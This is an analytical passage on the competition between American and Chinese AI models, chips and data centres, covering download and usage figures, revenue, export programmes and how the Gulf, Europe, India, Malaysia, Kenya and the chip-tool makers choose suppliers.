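Alibaba's Qwen models were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, Fortune (2026) reported in August 2026. Google's open models were downloaded 418 million times in 2026 and Meta's 227 million times, according to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year, more than any other country's, by Hugging Face's (2026) count. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 leading open models, finds that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and have since pulled further ahead.

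Download counts are a poor guide to how much a model is used. Automated systems may download the same model every time they start, while a bank that downloads a model once can run it for thousands of employees. Models with under 1 billion parameters, far too small to compete with ChatGPT, account for 83% of all-time downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Closed models don't appear in these figures. China blocks Hugging Face, so the counts also miss many downloads by Chinese developers, who have their own sites.

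OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, measures actual use more closely by counting tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In the week to 22 November, six of its nine most-used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, compared with 19 trillion for the three American models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026). A year earlier, only one of the top nine was Chinese.

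The ratio of nearly six to one is misleading, because it leaves out every model below ninth place. OpenRouter's total for the week was 210 trillion tokens:

111 ÷ 210 ≈ 53%

Chinese models therefore had at least 53% of the traffic, and American models had between 9% and 47%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 alone handled 31%. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's figures also exclude developers' own services, the big cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes prices easy to compare, so they are probably more willing than most to use a cheap model from an unfamiliar company.

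### Where the money goes

American models do better on OpenRouter when measured by spending. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending on writing software to a specification, the platform's largest spending category. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, so customers do pay to use Chinese models for demanding work.

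Across the whole industry the gap is much wider. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was bringing in $40 billion a year and Anthropic $65 billion, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Evli, a Finnish asset manager. The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic books the full price of tokens sold through cloud platforms, while OpenAI books only its share.

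Revenue understates the use of cheap models. If Chinese companies charged a sixth of the American price for every token, they would earn a tenth of the American revenue by selling about 60% as many tokens. This is only an illustration, because the Chinese revenue total also includes advertising and consumer apps. Revenue also excludes the use of self-hosted models. When a German manufacturer runs Qwen on its own Nvidia servers, Nvidia has earned money from the chips but Alibaba earns nothing. The popularity of Chinese models abroad can therefore increase the income of American hardware companies.

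Low revenue could still hurt the shared model layer later. Matsuoka expects the cost of training a frontier model to rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030. Chinese companies that give their models away would need some other business, or the state, to pay for the training.

### DeepSeek's map

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers. For the wider public, the best comparison across countries comes from Microsoft, which estimates AI use using anonymised data from its products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, low in North America and Europe, and minimal in South Korea and Israel.

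This looks more like a split than anything in the developer data, but users in several of these countries have little choice. American companies don't offer their chatbots in Russia, Cuba or Belarus. In much of Africa, DeepSeek was free when American services required a credit card, and Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted it there through telecoms partnerships. Republic World also linked DeepSeek's popularity in many places to its being the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones. China's strength in devices may therefore be helping its models gain users.

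Microsoft's figure of 89% for DeepSeek's share in China is hard to reconcile with data from QuestMobile, which tracks app use in China and had ByteDance's chatbot Doubao ahead of DeepSeek by August 2025. Microsoft's data presumably cover only some of the products and devices that Chinese people use. They probably also miss the use of DeepSeek's weights inside other companies' products, which is the most integrated kind of use.

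Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) measures how many people use any generative AI but has no new breakdown for DeepSeek. By the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South used generative AI, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap has grown from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points since the first half of 2025. Most working-age people in the Global South do not yet use generative AI, so market shares there could change quickly.

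### Is worldwide adoption a race?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that inventing a technology first matters less than the ability to spread it through the whole economy, which he calls diffusion capacity. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) draws on earlier industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States gained more from that era because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools into many industries. Japan later excelled at making semiconductors and consumer electronics, but the United States still got more out of computers.

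Microsoft's figures fit Ding's distinction between invention and diffusion. The United States makes most of the leading models but ranks 21st in use, at 33%, while the United Arab Emirates ranks first, at 70.1%. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China, about half the population, had used generative AI by the end of June 2026. These numbers don't show who is ahead in Ding's sense, because a student who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as a factory that has reorganised its production.

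If Ding is right, a country doesn't need its own technology stack to benefit from AI. Brazil could gain more from using a Chinese or American model widely in its hospitals and farms than from building its own, and neither supplier would lose as a result.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thinks much more depends on whose products people adopt. He told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the contest between the United States and China would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world used most, and that whoever gained that lead first would be hard to displace. Microsoft's January 2026 report likewise describes a race to promote each country's models. At that time, Smith thought the United States had the advantage in trust and advanced chips but warned that price and global reach were becoming critical, according to Coinlive's *China Surges Ahead In AI Race With DeepSeek*.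 Microsoft sells cloud services around the world, so it has an interest in governments treating adoption as a strategic contest.

Ding and Smith agree that adoption matters but differ over whether the supplier's lead lasts, which depends on how hard it is to switch. Switching models seems easy. A developer on OpenRouter can often do it by editing one line of code, and Tencent's newly launched Hy4 Flash was already in fourth place there in the week to 22 November. The speed of the Chinese gains is a reason to doubt that they will last. Smith's argument for a lasting lead is stronger in cloud services, where a customer that leaves also has to move its data, replace its security systems and retrain its staff.

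### What Chinese companies want

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that closed source gives a company only a temporary advantage, since even OpenAI's secrecy couldn't stop others from catching up. He said the embargo on advanced chips held DeepSeek back, and that money had never been the problem.

Alibaba has a more direct commercial reason to be open, because free models can bring customers to its cloud. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that he wanted Qwen to become the operating system of the AI era, and the company announced plans for its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. Jin and colleagues note that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai have moved from a mix of open and closed models towards openness.

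Huawei wants to sell chips. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that its best chip was a generation behind America's and that Huawei made up for this by connecting many chips together. Huawei's aims can conflict with those of Chinese model developers. Huawei gains if Chinese models run best on its Ascend chips, but a developer that wants users everywhere needs its models to run well on Nvidia chips too. Alibaba also designs its own chips.

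### Models tuned for Chinese chips

Open models could still help Chinese hardware spread. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes how the two became linked. A few weeks after R1's release, the Chinese company SiliconFlow showed it running on Huawei's Ascend cloud. In autumn 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp with support for Ascend and Cambricon chips from the first day, having already designed V3.1's number format for "next-gen domestic chips". Baidu used its own Kunlun chips for training as well as for running finished models, and continued training one model on more than 5,000 of them.

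This matters abroad because a buyer won't want an Ascend server if popular models run badly on it. Once DeepSeek and Huawei have adapted a well-known model to Ascend chips, Huawei can offer a foreign telecoms company a complete system with that model already working. Tao reports that vLLM Ascend, an open-source project for serving models on Huawei's chips, lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, one of the latest open models.

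But the same weights also run on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek wrote parts of V3.2 in TileLang, a programming language meant to work across different makes of chip, which makes the model less dependent on CUDA without making it equally dependent on Ascend. Huawei also has few chips to spare for export. A leading Chinese model that ran only on Ascend, or ran much better on it, would be far stronger evidence of a split, but none of the releases described here meets either condition.

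### Restrictions on the models themselves

Western restrictions on Chinese models have mostly applied to government devices and DeepSeek's own app. Australia banned DeepSeek from government systems in February 2025, and several US states and federal agencies did the same around that time. In June 2025, a German data-protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. None of these measures stopped private companies from running DeepSeek's model weights on their own servers.

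Access to American models is narrower. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to customers in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. The shutdown of Fable 5 in 2026 showed that US export controls can also cut off customers in friendly countries from a closed model. Chinese developers can use American open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but they have no lawful, direct access to the best closed models.

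People in China may be using American models indirectly, through Chinese models built by distillation. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build rival models this way, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it on a large scale through fake accounts. Tao cites a CNBC report that efforts to limit distillation and tighter access to Nvidia chips could widen the gap between the best Chinese and American models through 2027. If so, Chinese models have depended on American ones more than their popularity suggests, and blocking distillation would do more to separate the two countries' stacks at the model layer than banning an app would.

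China could also stop releasing its models openly. Its public policy favours openness, and Xi Jinping called for open-source development when he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026. But companies could still choose otherwise, and Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed. Users abroad would keep the weights they had downloaded, but these would soon be outdated. In cyber capabilities, the best open-weight model matches what closed models could do only six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

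## What other countries are buying and building

Most countries have no company that can make a leading AI chip or train a frontier model. They have to get both from abroad, and the United States and China now compete to supply them.

### The American and Chinese offers

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which promotes complete American AI systems to foreign buyers. Companies form consortia to offer hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications as one package. The program excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications.

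The Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages on 16 November 2026, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new official term for AI. American diplomats will offer the packages from a "menu", and the chosen consortia get faster export-licence reviews and priority for federal financing.

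None of this means anyone has bought a package. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the US government could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack. That probably suits buyers better, since few countries get every layer from one supplier.

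In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a scheme it describes as spreading "democratic AI". It offers to help governments build data centres at home and adapt ChatGPT to local needs, and expects partner countries to invest in OpenAI's wider infrastructure in return. Stanford researchers reviewed this offer and similar ones from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. According to CIO Dive, they found that OpenAI's offer might improve access to frontier models but gives customers no more control over the underlying systems. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* calls Nvidia both a main promoter and a main beneficiary of "AI sovereignty".

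*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) compares these contracts to the concessions that gave foreign companies exclusive rights over Middle Eastern oil land. It acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to extract a resource already in the ground, while AI companies say they are bringing the resource with them. Still, the customer depends on a foreign company and on that company's government. For example, foreign customers had no say in when the Commerce Department's export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began, or in when they ended on 30 June 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

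China is trying to become self-reliant in AI while offering to cooperate with other countries. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed AI hardware and software under its own control. Three months later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for shared infrastructure, open-source development and help for poorer countries. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai.

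Buyers abroad can download China's open models, but few can get its AI chips. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered small numbers of an older Ascend chip to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed a sale. For now, China can also export telecoms equipment and finance much more easily than AI computing power.

### Who runs the world's data centres

A data centre can stand in one country, belong to a company from another and run on chips from a third. In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI Compute Sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu therefore separately examine how much AI computing power a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips.

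Researchers used the customer websites of nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, that together hold about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the companies had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips. Nine of those countries had only chips suited to running finished models.

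American companies ran 87 of these AI hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Only 26 hubs were in the United States and 22 in China, which gives a minimum for each side's hubs abroad:

American: 87 − 26 = 61

Chinese: 39 − 22 = 17

Chinese cloud companies have a real presence outside China, but Nvidia supplied most of the chips, so a Chinese-run hub may still depend on American hardware. If sovereignty means having data centres on home soil run by domestic companies, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have it.

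A hub with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with tens of thousands. TIME noted that an earlier census by the same team had this limitation and also left out chips that governments hold or that technology companies keep for themselves.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. It weights the projects by investment to account for their size. The table shows who operates them. "Domestic" means a company from the host country, excluding American and Chinese companies.

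| Measure | American | Chinese | Domestic | Not identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of projects | 18% | 8% | 10% | 53% |
| Investment | 48% | 5% | 11% | 36% |
| Investment in AI projects | 56% | 0% | 19% | 25% |

Every AI project whose processors are known used American designs. Only five countries had both American and Chinese operators: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Another 26 had American operators but no Chinese ones, and eight had Chinese operators but no American ones.

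This looks like a split among the companies that run data centres, but the list of five is incomplete. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) notes that Malaysia hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres. The sample probably misses other overlaps because public information on Chinese projects is scarce. Its data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf deals.

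The operator's nationality matters because governments can give orders to their own companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues combine their 48% with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is on American soil:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

By this estimate, the US government could claim some legal authority over about three-quarters of the world's capacity. The estimate combines working capacity with planned spending, and a legal claim is weaker than control. But that authority helps explain why the November 2026 rule is more lenient towards American-run data centres in Malaysia than towards Malaysian ones. American operators give the US government a second way to enforce its rules after the chips have left the United States.

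*Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) attributes the reach of American and Chinese clouds to both economic forces and security interests. Case studies of individual countries show how governments weigh the two and what terms they accept, but a handful can't show how typical those terms are. Announced data centres may not be built as planned. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12% of the projects they studied.

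### The Gulf: American chips on American terms

G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, used to buy Huawei equipment and invest in Chinese technology companies. It cut those ties before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. According to The Decoder, the UAE excluded Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia and Microsoft products.

In May 2025 G42, OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The chips needed American licences, and the Commerce Department did not let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips until November 2025. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, got permission for the same number. Both had to accept security and reporting requirements.

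Saudi Arabia has kept more of its Chinese suppliers. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and the state oil company Aramco has run DeepSeek's models in its own data centre. American conditions on Humain's chips therefore don't cover everything else the country buys.

The newest deal is the largest. On 23 November 2026 Washington agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The announcement does not name the chips, but if they match the average Nvidia chip of 2026, at about 3.9 H100s each, the total is:

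300,000 × 3.9 ≈ 1.2 million H100-equivalents

That is more than Huawei's output this year, and over 20 times what the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country. But only 100,000 of the chips are for Qatar's national AI company, QAI. The other 200,000 are for American-run data centres in Qatar. The deal also regulates who may enter the buildings, who may use the chips remotely and how operators must check their customers.

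These terms are hard to reconcile with Bratton's listing of the Gulf as a separate stack. The Gulf states supply land, energy and money, and their companies own some of the machines, but the United States decides how many chips arrive and who may use them.

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 showed that data centres in the Gulf are also vulnerable to attack. Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the UAE and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. A Gulf government can't remove that danger by changing its chip supplier. Washington was still willing to approve the Qatar deal nine months after the war began, so the attacks have not ended American interest in building there.

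### Europe tries to reduce its dependence on American clouds

European Union countries host 27 of the hubs in the Oxford census, one more than the United States. European companies run only six hubs worldwide, so non-European companies must run at least 21 of the 27.

The most ambitious plan is EuroStack, which calls for European chips, clouds, software and AI. A 2025 report for the Bertelsmann Foundation estimated that it would cost €300 billion over ten years. The Chamber of Progress, a US lobby group with funding from Google and Amazon, put the cost at more than €5 trillion. The group presumably assumed that Europe would replace far more of its imports, and the group's funders would lose business if Europe tried. Still, €300 billion looks low for a plan that starts with chips, because Europe has few of the factories it would need.

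The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is narrower and would restrict foreign cloud companies from handling sensitive work. Huynh expects this to reduce dependence in critical sectors, but also to raise costs and create a shortage of some capabilities in the near term. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026), written before the Commission published its proposal, opposes excluding suppliers by nationality. It recommends faster permits for data centres, more electricity and deeper capital markets instead.

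European "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, have to keep their expensive hardware busy almost all the time to pay for it, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Defence, healthcare and other regulated customers don't provide enough work. Many of the largest neoclouds therefore rent spare capacity to the American giants they hope to replace, and they rely on Nvidia for money as well as chips.

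Reserving sensitive work for European companies could keep the data involved out of reach of American law, but the neoclouds would still run on American chips, and there may not be enough reserved work to support them. If the plan succeeded, Europe would have a partly separate stack of its own, contrary to forecasts of a two-way split.

### India buys from both sides at different layers

The Indian government's main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, pays for shared computing power and for Indian-language models from companies such as Sarvam AI. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) puts its budget at about $1.14 billion. In December 2025, Microsoft alone promised to invest about 15 times as much in India, $17.5 billion over four years. Neither sum measures working capacity, but the difference suggests that American companies will own much of the AI infrastructure built in India.

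Singh and Sengupta treat sovereignty as a budgeting problem. Their government divides its money between data, computing power, models and local norms, and each extra rupee brings a smaller gain than the last. Data and computing power also reinforce each other, so a country that has plenty of one and little of the other will struggle to control its own models. The government then chooses how open to be to foreign technology. Openness brings benefits that grow more slowly as it increases, while the risk from dependence grows in proportion. Setting the extra benefit equal to the extra risk gives the best level of openness, *O*:

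*O* = (1 − α)*g* ÷ (λ*p*) − 1/*k*

Here α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty, *g* and *k* describe the benefits of openness, and λ*p* is the harm from being exposed. If an American shutdown makes dependence look twice as risky, λ*p* doubles and the country should become less open. It should rarely close itself off completely, because the first steps towards openness bring the largest gains.

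The model measures openness as a single quantity, so India can't use it to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. India chooses suppliers separately at each layer of the stack. It relies on American chips and clouds and has kept Huawei out of its 5G networks, but in January 2025 its technology minister said that Indian servers would host DeepSeek's open models. In February 2026, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains.

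Brookings (2026) recommends this kind of policy, which it calls "managed interdependence". It says a government should list its dependencies layer by layer, find alternative suppliers where it can, and make switching easier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it. Jeffrey Ding's account of diffusion supports the same conclusion.

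### Malaysia and Kenya use both

Huynh describes Malaysia's decision to host both Amazon and Alibaba as a way of keeping an exit option. Hosting both also exposes data centres in Malaysia to two foreign legal systems.

Malaysia has found that it has little freedom to choose between American and Chinese AI chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips for a national AI project. Her office withdrew the statement within about a day, after it drew attention in Washington, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. Two months later Malaysia began requiring permits for the export of American AI chips, which Washington had wanted to curb smuggling.

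The November 2026 rule is a harder test because it makes it more difficult for Malaysian data-centre companies to get American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower standing in the export-control system.

A Malaysian company that can't get a licence could sell to an American operator or turn to Huawei. Huawei is short of chips, so the rule will probably first increase the American share of Malaysia's data centres. A working cluster of several thousand Huawei Ascend chips with Malaysian customers, unlike another announcement, would be good evidence that the rule had pushed the country towards a Chinese stack.

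In Africa, the main difficulty is getting any AI computing power at all. In the Oxford census, South Africa was the only African country with a public-cloud AI hub. The United States has 20,000 times as many secure internet servers per person as low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Compute*. Some Kenyan start-ups work at night, when foreign computing power is cheaper to rent.

Kenya has dealt with both Chinese and American suppliers. Huawei built its national data centre at Konza with Chinese financing. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a much larger project that would eventually reach one gigawatt, but it has reportedly stalled. The Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* blames a mismatch with real demand and advises American companies to offer smaller projects where these make more sense. Kenya's experience suggests that a modest data centre with a loan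 attached may be easier to complete than an enormous one. But Konza is a government data centre rather than an AI cluster, so it doesn't prove that Huawei could have delivered the larger project.

Elsewhere in Africa, Huawei is trying to put Chinese chips into existing data centres, while the African company Cassava plans to build five new ones with support from Nvidia and Google. Lacina Koné, head of the intergovernmental group Smart Africa, says Africa will deal with any supplier that can deliver processors.

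### The countries that make the tools

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have leverage that most buyers lack, because neither the United States nor China can easily replace what they sell. They could in theory have stayed neutral, but all three have largely gone along with American controls. They depend on the United States for security, they worry about China's military, and their companies use American parts and software that bring them within reach of US law.

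The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced lithography machines to China. In 2023, after months of American pressure, it also began requiring licences for the better machines of the previous generation, and Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment without naming China. In December 2024, the US extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made tools but exempted both countries because they had controls of their own.

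The Netherlands and Japan have both resisted going further. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over from Washington the export licensing of two older ASML models, so that Dutch officials would decide which sales to allow. China still accounted for 36% of ASML's sales in 2024 and about 40% of Tokyo Electron's. China's chip factories therefore still depend on equipment from the American-led side, as does much of the growth in Chinese production that might one day separate the stacks.

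South Korea has less freedom, because Samsung and SK Hynix make a large part of their ordinary memory chips in China. In 2025 Washington replaced their standing permission to send American tools to those factories with yearly approvals, so they now need American consent each year to keep the factories running. They also can't sell high-bandwidth memory to China.

The United States has tried to make this cooperation more permanent through Pax Silica. When it began in December 2025, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said the 21st century "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". Japan and South Korea signed its founding declaration, while the Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign there. In August 2026 the State Department launched a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related goods among allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods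 With Allies* (2026).

The declaration is a political statement and does not oblige its members to copy American export controls. The United States still has to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each time it wants them to adopt a new restriction, or threaten to apply US law to their companies.
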